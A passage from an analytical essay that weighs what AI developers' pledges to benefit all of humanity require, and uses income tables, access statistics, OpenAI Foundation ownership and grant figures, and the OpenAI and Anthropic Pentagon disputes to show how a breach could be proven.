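Hardly any technology could pass this test. A vaccine that saves a million children but causes a fatal allergic reaction in one would fail it. So would a good new bakery that forced the old one across the street to close. On this reading, OpenAI probably broke its mission soon after it released ChatGPT. The company also can't use a promise that nobody could keep to guide its decisions.

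Altman's 2026 principles suggest he did not understand the mission this way. He expects AI to be "hugely beneficial on the whole" and thinks "most people" could live more meaningful lives. He accepts a responsibility to minimize "local harms", which implies there will be some. But these are remarks in a blog post, and the company should not be allowed to ignore the word "all" in its certificate of incorporation.

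There are two more reasonable ways of taking "all" seriously. One is to judge each person's prospects when the developer makes a decision, rather than the outcome. The vaccine passes because it improves every child's chances. A chatbot would fail if its developer had good reason, when releasing it, to think it would leave some recognizable group, such as suicidal teenagers, worse off on balance. The evidence of breach would then be what the company knew and when. As Bernard and Hendrix describe the complaints, the states cite whistleblowers whose warnings should have alerted OpenAI to the dangers, and accuse the company of hurrying from one release to the next without enough safety testing. If the states can prove this for a particular release and a particular group, they will have come close to showing a breach.

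The other way is to accept that some people will lose, but require the developer to look for them and repair what harm it can. A company would break this version of the pledge if it had strong evidence that its product had harmed someone and refused to pay, or if it deliberately avoided finding out whether its product had harmed anyone.

A developer might prefer a third interpretation. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed that a change is an improvement if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never pay them. If AI makes the world $2 trillion richer and costs translators, illustrators and call-centre workers $300 billion, it easily passes this test.

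Amartya Sen objects that such tests are either unnecessary or unconvincing. If the winners do pay, no one has lost and the ordinary Pareto test is enough. If they don't, it is hard to see why the translator should be consoled by a payment she could have received but didn't. The test also measures gains and losses by what people would pay, so it gives more weight to people with more money, and it has no sensible way to price a death. It would turn "benefits all of humanity" into "does more good than harm", a respectable aim but not what OpenAI wrote. The test fits Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's pledges to "humanity" better.

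### The floor test

On the floor reading, what matters is how much each person has, not whether they have more than they would have had otherwise. The test requires a threshold, a list of who is covered, and a date. The developer keeps its pledge if everyone on the list has reached the threshold by that date, and breaks it if even one person has not. (This treats the pledge as a duty of result.)

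None of the three developers has supplied all these elements. Altman does not define his "excellent life" or give a date for it, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written nothing more precise about benefiting everyone. Until someone supplies the missing elements, an observer can measure how far people are from a given minimum but cannot say that a developer has missed it.

An invented example shows how the floor and Pareto tests differ. Five groups of equal size start with 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 units of income per person, and incomes within each group are equal. Then AI arrives, and nothing else changes.

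| | Poorest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Richest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 150 | 300 |
| After AI | 9 | 22 | 46 | 103 | 240 | 420 |
| After moving 3 units | 12 | 22 | 46 | 103 | 237 | 420 |

Total income rises by 40% and four of the five groups gain, but the poorest group loses 1 unit, so the outcome fails the Pareto test. It also fails to meet a minimum of 12 units for every group, though the poorest group was already below that before AI. It passes the Kaldor-Hicks test because the richest group could cover the loss ninety times over.

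Moving 3 units from the richest group, which gained 90, to the poorest fixes both failures. The first unit brings the poorest back to the baseline, and the other two lift them to the floor. Neither test addresses whether it is fair for the richest to keep the remaining 87 units, because neither compares the groups' shares.

With other numbers, the developer could pass one test and fail the other. If the floor were 9 instead of 12, the developer would pass the floor test without any transfer, even though AI had made the poorest people poorer. If AI had instead raised the poorest group from 10 to 11, nobody would have lost, but the group would still be below a floor of 12. A critic who uses the floor reading therefore does not have to show that AI harmed anyone, but does have to explain why the developer should be held responsible for poverty it did not cause.

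Repairing the loss is cheap in the example, so failing to do it looks bad. But a real developer cannot tax the people who gain from its products. A government can, so it may share the blame for a loss that goes unrepaired.

### Who can use AI at all

The lowest possible minimum is that everyone has some access to AI. OpenAI's products had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), and the company has since reported more than a billion active users across all its products (CTV News), or about one person in eight. The rest do not necessarily lack access, since some of them prefer a competitor's chatbot or do not want one.

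Some people cannot use ChatGPT because of where they live. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* omits China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela, and lists Ukraine "with certain exceptions". About a fifth of the world's population lives in the omitted places. Anyone who uses ChatGPT there risks having their account blocked.

If the minimum is access to ChatGPT, this is a plain failure, but OpenAI does not control all the causes. China's government blocks ChatGPT, and American sanctions restrict business with several of the other countries. A duty of effort would require OpenAI only to serve people where it lawfully can. If the minimum is access to *some* capable AI, China may already meet it without OpenAI's help, because people there have good AI systems from Chinese companies. Even under the Charter, which counts helping others, OpenAI could hardly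 take credit for that.

A larger group is offline. The ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimated in November 2026 that this group includes 2 billion people, almost a quarter of humanity. In high-income countries 93% of people use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries.

Most people who are offline live within reach of a mobile network. According to the ITU, about 97% of people are covered by at least a 3G network but only 76% are online, so at least 21% have coverage but don't use the internet. Price is one obstacle. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan typically costs 6.1% of average income, three times the widely used target of 2%. Many people also have no phone. In low-income countries, only 57% of those aged ten and over own one.

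The developers did not cause any of this. On the Pareto reading it would not count against them, because a farmer who was offline in 2022 and is still offline has lost nothing. On the floor reading it counts heavily, and we have to ask what OpenAI has done about it. Evidence of effort might include versions of ChatGPT that run on basic phones or deals with mobile networks to carry it free of charge, but a general hope that prices will fall would not be enough.

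### How good the access is

A person who can open ChatGPT may still get much less from it than another user does. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English. Among languages with at least a million active users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have had the fastest growth in share of users since July 2023. That threshold excludes most of the world's languages, and the figures don't measure how good the answers are in any language. A minimum standard across languages would need a different test, such as asking the system the same medical and legal questions in two hundred languages and setting a minimum accuracy that it must reach in each.

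OpenAI also reports that use has grown fastest, in relative terms, in countries with lower human development, a United Nations measure that combines income, health and education. Growth rates can look high when the starting point is low. If weekly users rise from 1% to 5% of people in a poor country and from 20% to 40% in a rich one, use grows fivefold in the poor country and only doubles in the rich one, but the gap between them widens from 19 to 35 percentage points. Judging whether everyone has reached a minimum requires knowing how many people are still below it. OpenAI described its results as showing that AI is benefiting "a large swath of humanity", which is a fair description but a weaker claim than benefiting "all" of humanity.

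In February, OpenAI had about 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users, so more than nine in ten weekly ChatGPT users were on the free version. OpenAI can reasonably count this in its favour, because a free product is the most direct way to reach people with little money. But free and paid plans have different models and usage limits, and the gap could matter more as AI systems take on longer and more valuable work.

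Whether free users reach the minimum depends on whether it is fixed or rises over time. Today's free ChatGPT is more capable than any AI system on sale in early 2023, so everyone who can get online would now reach a minimum fixed at that level. If the minimum were instead some fraction of what the highest-paying customers get, it would rise with every new model, and free users could fall below it even as their own service improved. Altman wrote of putting AI systems "with a lot of compute power into the hands of everyone", which sounds like more than a basic free plan.

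### Access, welfare and rights

A developer could meet a minimum standard for access to AI while leaving people destitute, or improve people's lives without giving them an account. A woman with ChatGPT on her phone may still have no clean water or doctor. Her neighbour, who has never owned a phone, may be alive because a nurse used AI to diagnose his tuberculosis.

OpenAI has more control over access than over welfare, which also depends on governments, wars and harvests. In February 2026, OpenAI valued the OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company at more than $180 billion. If the Foundation could sell all of it at that price and divide the money among the 2 billion people who are offline, each would get a single payment of about $90, which might buy a cheap phone but would not provide an excellent life. No single company could meet a duty to achieve a high minimum of welfare for everyone,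 so it would be unfair to say that OpenAI had broken its pledge because poverty still exists. A duty to work towards that minimum would require OpenAI to show that reaching the poorest people affects what it builds and what it spends.

A floor of rights would entitle every person to certain protections, whatever happened to their income. One might be that no company collects a child's personal data without a parent's consent. On October 13, 2026, lawyers for a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over OpenAI's acquisition of children's data. Bernard and Hendrix found that collecting and using such data without proper consent was also the second main charge in the states' complaints. If OpenAI collected even one child's data without a parent's consent, it would have breached that floor, even if the child lost nothing measurable and learned a lot from ChatGPT. OpenAI decides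 what data it collects, so it could not blame a government or a rival for the breach.

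## If the benefits must be widely shared

In the five-group example, moving 3 units of income to the poorest group satisfied both the Pareto test and a floor of 12, but the richest group kept most of what AI had added. The developer could still be in breach on the distributive reading, because that reading concerns how the gains are shared.

### The distributive test

Let gᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ be group i's gain over the baseline, and let G be the sum of all the groups' gains. Group i's share of the gains is gᵢ / G. The developer breaks its pledge if and only if the shares are too uneven by some stated measure.

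| | Poorest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Richest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income before AI | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 150 | 300 |
| Income after AI and the transfer | 12 | 22 | 46 | 103 | 237 | 420 |
| Gain | 2 | 2 | 6 | 23 | 87 | 120 |
| Share of the gains | 1.7% | 1.7% | 5.0% | 19.2% | 72.5% | 100% |
| Share of total income before | 3.3% | 6.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Share of total income after | 2.9% | 5.2% | 11.0% | 24.5% | 56.4% | 100% |

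The poorest group's income grew by 20%, but total income grew by 40%, so the group's share fell from 3.3% to 2.9%. The richest fifth of the people received 72.5% of the gains.

Whether this is a breach depends on the measure, so two people could accept every figure in the table and still disagree about what the pledge requires. A lenient measure would require only that the poorest group's share of total income not fall. The poorest would then need 14 units, so the richest would have to give up 2 more. If the richest could keep no more than half of the gains, they would have to give up 27 more. If the gains had to be split equally, they would have to give up 63 more.

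Shares also don't measure whether people are doing well. If AI halved everyone's income, each group's share of the total would stay the same. The distributive test therefore makes sense only when there is an overall gain to divide. A developer could pass it and still fail the Pareto test, for example if AI added 10 units to each of the four poorer groups and took 5 from the richest.

### What to share, and among whom

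The example measures income, but "benefits" could also mean the use of AI, ownership of the companies that make it, or control over it. Suppose a company builds a harbour in a fishing village and lets every boat use it, while the profits go to shareholders in the capital. The villagers share the use of the harbour but not its ownership. OpenAI did not choose among these meanings when it wrote "Broadly distributed benefits" in its Charter. Control falls mainly under the procedural reading.

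Income is the hardest to measure. The payroll studies of young workers cover one group that may have lost, but a test of whether the benefits are widely shared must also include everyone who gained, such as shareholders and people who now pay less for a translation.

The other choice is which population to count. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes $50 million in grants, announced in October 2026, to 163 nonprofits in 35 US states and Washington, D.C. The first round went to 208 community organizations across the United States, according to the Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The grants are spread widely among Americans, but about 96% of humanity lives elsewhere. The Foundation's medical research could reach much further, since doctors anywhere could use a treatment for Alzheimer's disease if patients could afford it.

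### Who uses AI

Microsoft publishes a quarterly estimate of generative AI use in 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). It measures the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the quarter. The worldwide share rose from 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026 to 18.8% in the second, the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reported.

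On average, 28.8% of working-age people used AI in the Global North, roughly the world's richer countries, compared with 16.2% in the Global South. The gap had widened, according to *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. If Microsoft weights these averages by population, the Global North has about 21% of the world's working-age people and 32% of its AI users. That is uneven, but not extremely so for a technology most people first encountered four years ago.

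The United States, the companies' home market, ranks only 21st in AI use, at 33.0% of working-age people. The share is 64.3% in Singapore and 13.4% in Thailand.

OpenAI's finding that ChatGPT has grown fastest in less developed countries is compatible with Microsoft's widening gap, because OpenAI was comparing growth rates.

Counting users probably makes access look more equal than it is. A student who asks a chatbot one question a month counts the same as a lawyer who runs AI agents all day. A national average also doesn't show who the users are. Thailand's 13.4% could be mostly office workers in Bangkok or could include many rice farmers.

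Microsoft's figures also cover every developer's products, so they can support a claim about the industry as a whole. A claim against OpenAI would need figures for ChatGPT alone, broken down by country and household income, and preferably by how much computing power each group of users receives.

### Who owns the gains

OpenAI once had an unusually direct plan for sharing the profits from AGI. From 2019 to 2025, it capped what investors could earn and gave its nonprofit the right to all profits above the cap. OpenAI presented this as a way to make sure that any outsized profits from AGI would benefit humanity, according to Not For Private Gain. The nonprofit's ordinary shareholding was only about 2%, according to reporting from 2023.

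The October 2025 restructuring replaced that right with ordinary shares. The Foundation received 26% of the common equity, worth about $130 billion at the time. It also received a warrant, which gives it the right to obtain more shares if the value of OpenAI's shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. The Foundation got a much better deal than the one under discussion in January 2025, when reports put its future stake at about $30 billion.

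The stake has since grown. At the end of 2025 the Foundation's OpenAI holdings were worth about $167 billion, more than the assets of any other American charity, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $140.2 billion of this was equity and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares. By September 2026 the stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

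The nonprofit's old entitlement was worth most if OpenAI became enormously valuable, so these sums do not show whether the public gained from the exchange. Let V be the total value that OpenAI eventually produces for its owners and C the value at which the caps take effect. The old entitlement was worth roughly 0.02V up to the cap, and 0.02C + (V − C) beyond it. The nonprofit's present stake is worth 0.26V, plus whatever the warrant brings. OpenAI has not published the details of the caps, so the table uses an invented C of $2 trillion.

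| OpenAI's total value | Nonprofit's part under the old terms | The 26% stake without the warrant |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $3,040 billion | $1,300 billion |

The new terms are far better for the public until OpenAI is worth about $2.65 trillion, roughly a third more than the cap assumed here. Above that, the old terms are better, and their advantage grows quickly. Suppose OpenAI will end up worth either $1 trillion or $5 trillion. Leaving the warrant aside, the old terms had the higher expected value if the chance of the larger outcome was above 12%. With a higher cap, the larger outcome would have to be more likely or more valuable for the old terms to be better.

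The warrant could close the gap. A tenfold rise from October 2025 would make OpenAI worth about $5 trillion, ignoring any new shares. The warrant would then have to bring the Foundation another $1.74 trillion, or about 35% of the company, to match the old terms in the table. It is unclear from the $26.8 billion figure in the tax filing whether it would. Ignoring the long wait, that figure could represent a 10% chance of $268 billion, which would be far too little, or a 1% chance of $2.7 trillion, which would be more than enough.

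### OpenAI's case and the critics' case

OpenAI could argue that it already shares the benefits widely by offering its product cheaply. Its June 2026 policy agenda put democratization first among its principles, and most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. Suppose a billion users each get $10 a month more in value from OpenAI's products than they pay. They would gain $120 billion a year, more than half the value of the Foundation's entire stake. The $10 is invented, but even at $1 a month the users would gain $12 billion a year, far more than the Foundation gives away.

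This argument is strong if the pledge is about use but weaker if it is about ownership, because free users have no claim on next year's service. OpenAI could raise its prices or reserve its best models for companies that pay more, and its shareholders would profit while the users would have nothing to sell.

OpenAI's case also rests on the Foundation. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, argued that the Foundation's stake will be worth more as the company succeeds, and that the Foundation will use it to pay for philanthropy. He also emphasized that the nonprofit now has access to major resources before AGI arrives. Under the caps, it might have waited many years and received nothing. Not For Private Gain, though critical of the restructuring, agrees that the stake lets the nonprofit start spending sooner.

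OpenAI's defenders could also question whether the company would have become so valuable under the old terms. AI development is very expensive, as Lévesque points out, and companies have to keep raising money. If investors had refused to fund the next generation of models without unlimited returns, the right to everything above the cap would have been worth nothing. This is a reasonable argument for changing the terms, but it does not show that the public received a fair price for the change.

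The critics mainly complain that the public lost a right OpenAI had promised it. They have the stronger argument about very large profits, because a pledge about AGI has to cover them. If OpenAI builds systems that do most economically valuable work, it could be worth many trillions of dollars, and the cap would have directed most of that to the nonprofit. Now others own 74% of the common equity, though the warrant could change that share. Someone who thinks AGI is unlikely to produce such profits should prefer the new terms, but OpenAI is poorly placed to make that argument.

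Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would be better for the public. The Foundation collects if the shares rise tenfold in year 14, but gets nothing from the warrant if the rise takes 16 years.

OpenAI has also proposed that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% equity stake. If OpenAI issued new shares, every existing owner's stake would shrink slightly, and the Foundation's would fall from 26% to about 24.7%. If the shares came from the Foundation, its stake would fall to 21% and the other owners would lose nothing. Not For Private Gain has asked where the shares would come from, and OpenAI has not clarified. Either plan might spread ownership more widely among Americans, but using the Foundation's shares would take them from a charity meant to serve all of humanity.

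Anthropic and Google have made weaker promises about distribution, and neither reserves a comparable stake for a charity with a public mission, so OpenAI does better on ownership. Lévesque argues that the differences between the three companies' structures matter less than they seem to, because all three ultimately resolve conflicts in favour of financial interests. Anthropic has no operating profit to divide yet. Its filing for the first nine months of 2026, which Lévesque cites, records an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion. Its owners have so far gained only through the value of their shares.

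### What the Foundation has paid out

The Foundation's wealth benefits other people only when the Foundation spends it. In 2025 it awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organizations, or roughly one dollar for every $4,000 it held at the end of the year. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, a California grant maker, called the initial grants "embarrassingly small" for an organization with OpenAI's resources, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*.

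Spending rose sharply in 2026. In March OpenAI announced that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in medical research, the effects of AI on jobs, protection against AI's risks, and community programs. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that by early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and had paid out several hundred million dollars. Approvals are therefore ahead of schedule, though much of the money has not yet been paid out.

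When OpenAI restructured, it announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning practical ways of reducing the technology's risks, but it gave no date for spending the money. The $1 billion announced in March includes early investments towards the $25 billion, but also covers other work. Even if all of it counted, the Foundation would need 25 years to spend the full amount at that rate.

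Not For Private Gain compares this with the rule that American private foundations must distribute 5% of their assets a year. On a stake of $200 billion, that would be $10 billion a year, and the Foundation would meet its commitment in two and a half years. The rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which is not a private foundation, but it gives some idea of what lawmakers consider a reasonable pace of giving for a rich charity.

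The Foundation has good reasons to give more slowly. Most of its wealth is OpenAI stock, which it cannot spend like cash, and every share it sells reduces its part of any later profits. It also needs people who can choose good grants, because $10 billion in bad grants would not benefit humanity more than $1 billion in good ones. In *Come build the OpenAI Foundation*, the Foundation described its team as "still small" and advertised more than 20 roles.

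But OpenAI's own expectations about AGI make a slow schedule hard to defend. Not For Private Gain cites an interview in which Altman predicted that OpenAI would have a system he considered AGI running internally before 2027. If he is right, money to protect people from the dangers of AI is worth much more in the next few years than in the 2040s.

How much a grant benefits the public also depends on who would have paid without it. In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be contributing from their businesses, according to Not For Private Gain. If OpenAI's business would have paid for its part anyway, the Foundation's grant saved shareholders money and gave the public nothing extra.

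### Figures and dates that would settle it

None of the three developers has said how widely the benefits must be shared, so anyone testing the pledge has to propose a figure and defend it. The following tests are fairly lenient.

| What people share | What would show a breach | Date | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The rate of AI use in the Global South, divided by the rate in the Global North, is lower than in mid-2026 | Mid-2028 | 56% |
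| Income | The poorest fifth of humanity has a smaller share of world income than it would have had without AI | End of 2030 | Unknown |
| Ownership | The Foundation's stake and warrant have a lower expected value than its old stake and right to profits above the caps | OpenAI's first public share sale | Unknown |
| Philanthropy | The Foundation has paid out less than the $25 billion it committed | End of 2028 | Less than $1 billion |

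The test for use requires only that the gap not grow in relative terms. Two years should be long enough to tell a lasting trend from a bad quarter. A worse ratio would count against the whole industry, and against OpenAI if ChatGPT's figures showed the same pattern.

The income test needs more time because household survey data come out slowly. It will also remain the most open to dispute, because it depends on an estimate of what incomes would have been without AI and on a rule for dividing responsibility among the developers.

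On ownership, Not For Private Gain has said it would be satisfied if the stake and warrant together roughly matched the expected value of what the nonprofit had before, based on the financial projections OpenAI gave its investors. OpenAI could settle much of this dispute now by publishing the old caps and the number of shares in the warrant. Its share sale, reportedly planned for 2027 or sooner, is a natural deadline because outside investors will also want to know how many new shares the Foundation could claim.

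The date for the $25 billion comes from applying the 5% rule from mid-2026. OpenAI could reasonably argue for a later date, since building a medical research program takes years and a falling share price would leave less to spend. It would then have to name that date and say how much it expects to have paid out by the end of each year until then.

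## If certain acts are ruled out

On the side-constraint reading, the pledge forbids certain acts. Showing that a developer broke it therefore doesn't require the figures that would settle whether people share the benefits widely. Most of those figures do not exist yet.

### The side-constraint test

If the pledge rules out a list of acts, the developer breaks it if, and only if, it does something on the list. Suppose a developer's products save 100,000 lives a year through better diagnosis, but it also sells one government a system for finding and jailing the government's critics. If helping to jail critics is on the list, the developer has broken its pledge, even though someone weighing the lives saved against the harm might still approve of the developer.

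The philosopher Robert Nozick, who popularized the idea of side constraints in the 1970s, distinguished them from the goal of minimizing wrongs. A sheriff with that goal would punish an innocent man if doing so stopped a mob from killing five others, while a sheriff who treated punishing the innocent as forbidden would refuse. The difference matters because developers often argue that if they turned a customer away, a less careful company would take the work. That may be a good argument about reducing harm, but it does not excuse a forbidden act.

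A breach seems easiest to show if the pledge rules out certain acts, since a critic needs only one documented act and its date. But someone must first list the forbidden acts. OpenAI commits in its Charter to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power", which describes the forbidden acts without naming any.

### What the Charter forbids

"Harm humanity" could mean harming some people or harming humankind as a whole. If harming some people is enough, a single death that ChatGPT helped to cause might be a breach, and the test becomes almost as strict as the Pareto test. If only harm to humankind as a whole counts, the clause covers an engineered pandemic but not the massacre of one small nation, which is an implausible reading. The law on crimes against humanity offers a sensible middle course, because it covers widespread or systematic attacks on any civilian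 population. The victims can be a small share of humankind, but an isolated killing does not qualify. The word "harm" also brings back the problem of the baseline, which a list of named acts would avoid.

It is harder to judge whether a use of AI concentrates power "unduly". A tax office that uses AI to catch fraud gains power over taxpayers, but courts can overturn its decisions and voters can replace the government. If the same office used AI to work out which taxpayers support the opposition, it could help the government stay in office regardless of what voters wanted. A workable test would be whether the people subject to a power can still challenge it and take it back. OpenAI has not adopted this or any other test for "unduly".

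The word "enabling" gives a developer the most leeway. A locksmith who sells tools to the public has not enabled burglary in any sense worth condemning just because one customer turns out to be a burglar, but he has if the customer told him which house he was going to rob. Similarly, under the United Nations' draft articles on state responsibility, a state that helps another commit a wrong shares responsibility if it knows the circumstances. By that standard, a developer breaches the Charter's clause if it keeps supplying its models to a customer when it knows, or has strong reason to believe, that the customer is using them for a forbidden purpose. Deliberately avoiding finding out should not excuse the developer.

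Military work is where developers have come closest to writing the list themselves.

### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018 Google employees protested against the company's part in Project Maven, a US defence department programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google then published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

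In February 2025 Google removed the list. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained why in a blog post. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Under the new principles, Google pursues projects whose likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, with human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

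Google changed its pledge openly, publishing and defending the new text, but nobody outside the company agreed to release it from the old one. The change made a breach much harder to prove. A critic who could once have pointed to a single weapon now has to show that the weapon's risks outweighed its benefits, and Google itself decides how to weigh them.

The value of any new evidence therefore depends on when the act took place. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reported on records showing close ties between the US military and Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Any weapons work Google did before February 2025 would have broken its promise. A month later the list of excluded acts was gone, so the same work would not have breached it, although people could still argue that the work did not "benefit humanity".

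### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) reports that OpenAI also used to ban the use of its technology for warfare, and deleted the ban from its terms of service without announcing it. On February 27, 2026, Altman announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon with AI for classified work.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines". The Pentagon may not use the company's technology for domestic mass surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI argued that the American military needs strong AI because its adversaries are adopting the technology, and that a good future requires AI companies to work closely with the democratic process. OpenAI also wanted to calm a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

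The contract language OpenAI has published is weaker than the red lines. The Pentagon is allowed to use the system for "all lawful purposes". The limit on autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control. The policy OpenAI cites requires rigorous testing of autonomous weapons, which implies that it does not ban them all.

The surveillance clause originally ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued that this wording would allow monitoring with almost any constraint. It also pointed out that the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency buys phone location data and believes it needs no warrant to do so. The agency might not regard such data as private.

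On March 2 OpenAI announced new wording that answers much of this criticism. It prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including by using data bought from companies. OpenAI also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), could not use the service without a new agreement.

Critics then objected to the words "deliberate" and "intentionally". American agencies have long collected Americans' communications while spying on foreigners, and they call this collection incidental. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept that the Pentagon might not count compiling files on citizens from existing databases as "surveillance". Neither Carson nor The Intercept is neutral, since Anthropic partly funds a political group that Carson co-founded and The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, but anyone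 can check their objection against the wording.

OpenAI's better argument is that it does not rely on the contract alone. It says that its models run only in the cloud, not on drones or other devices, that its own filters check how the Pentagon uses them, and that its engineers with security clearances are involved. It also says the contract sets today's laws as the standard, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by rewriting its policies. If those safeguards work as described, OpenAI could detect a forbidden use and stop it.

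It is less certain whether OpenAI may block lawful uses. Transformer quoted the procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman, who asked which part of the contract prevails if OpenAI's filters block something lawful. The answer is in text that OpenAI has not released, and its head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, denied any obligation to share it. CNBC reported that Altman told staff the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, would have the final say over how the Pentagon uses the contract.

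The military and OpenAI have also negotiated over the filters. The military wanted "minimal refusal rates", according to records that Biddle obtained through a lawsuit (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the phrase is not in the final version of the $200 million contract, according to Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026). The request is not evidence that OpenAI agreed to it. Caroline Zier, who is now in charge of OpenAI's limits on military use, has a Pentagon background, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She should know how the department interprets such clauses, though critics may worry that she interprets them the same way.

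So far the public record does not show a breach. The Charter contains no ban on military work, and nobody has documented the Pentagon using OpenAI's models for anything the red lines exclude. It would be evidence of a breach if the military used the models to profile large numbers of Americans and OpenAI either knew or had switched off the filters that would have detected it. Such evidence would almost certainly be classified, so the public may never see it. OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing the contract's limits in full and letting an outside auditor with a security clearance report each year on whether the Pentagon had kept to them.

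### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on February 26. A week later Hegseth formally declared that using Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", and the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

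The main sticking point was data that the government can buy. According to Transformer's retelling of the New York Times' account, Anthropic would have let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under the foreign surveillance law, but wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use it on commercial data about Americans, such as their movements and web browsing. Amodei had argued that it would probably be constitutional for the government to record every public conversation in the country. He argued that the government could then use AI to map the loyalties of most citizens from these recordings, which would otherwise be of little use.

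This is the real disagreement between the two companies. OpenAI holds that current law, backed by the company's own technical controls, is mostly the right limit. One argument for this view is that voters elect legislators but not Amodei. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* interpreted Altman's call for democratic decisions about AI as partly a jab at Anthropic for this reason. But legislators wrote the surveillance laws when analysing everyone's data was impractical, and any supplier may decline a legal job. A promise not to help with anything unlawful also adds very little, since the law already forbids that. The side-constraint reading therefore has to exclude some lawful acts if it is to mean anything.

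Anthropic challenged the designation, but a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld it on September 25 (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)). The 2–1 majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

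On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The company also warned that the government could punish American firms for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)).

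Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of compliance at a cost. Anthropic had stated two limits, refused a powerful customer's demand to drop them, and lost the customer. A company that did not mean its limits would have been much less likely to refuse, although Anthropic may also have been protecting its reputation with other customers and its staff. If the appeals court's ruling stands, the next developer will know that keeping such a limit can cost it more than one contract. That risk could explain a decision to drop the limit, but would not excuse it unless the government actually compelled the company.

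Anthropic could keep both limits and still break its pledge. Its surveillance limit, like OpenAI's, protects only Americans, so neither company has ruled out helping the United States watch the population of another country. If mass surveillance of Americans harms humanity, so does mass surveillance of people elsewhere.

### Stopping to help a rival

The Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with a rival and start assisting it only if the rival is a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI made the promise because it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. It would settle the details case by case, and suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

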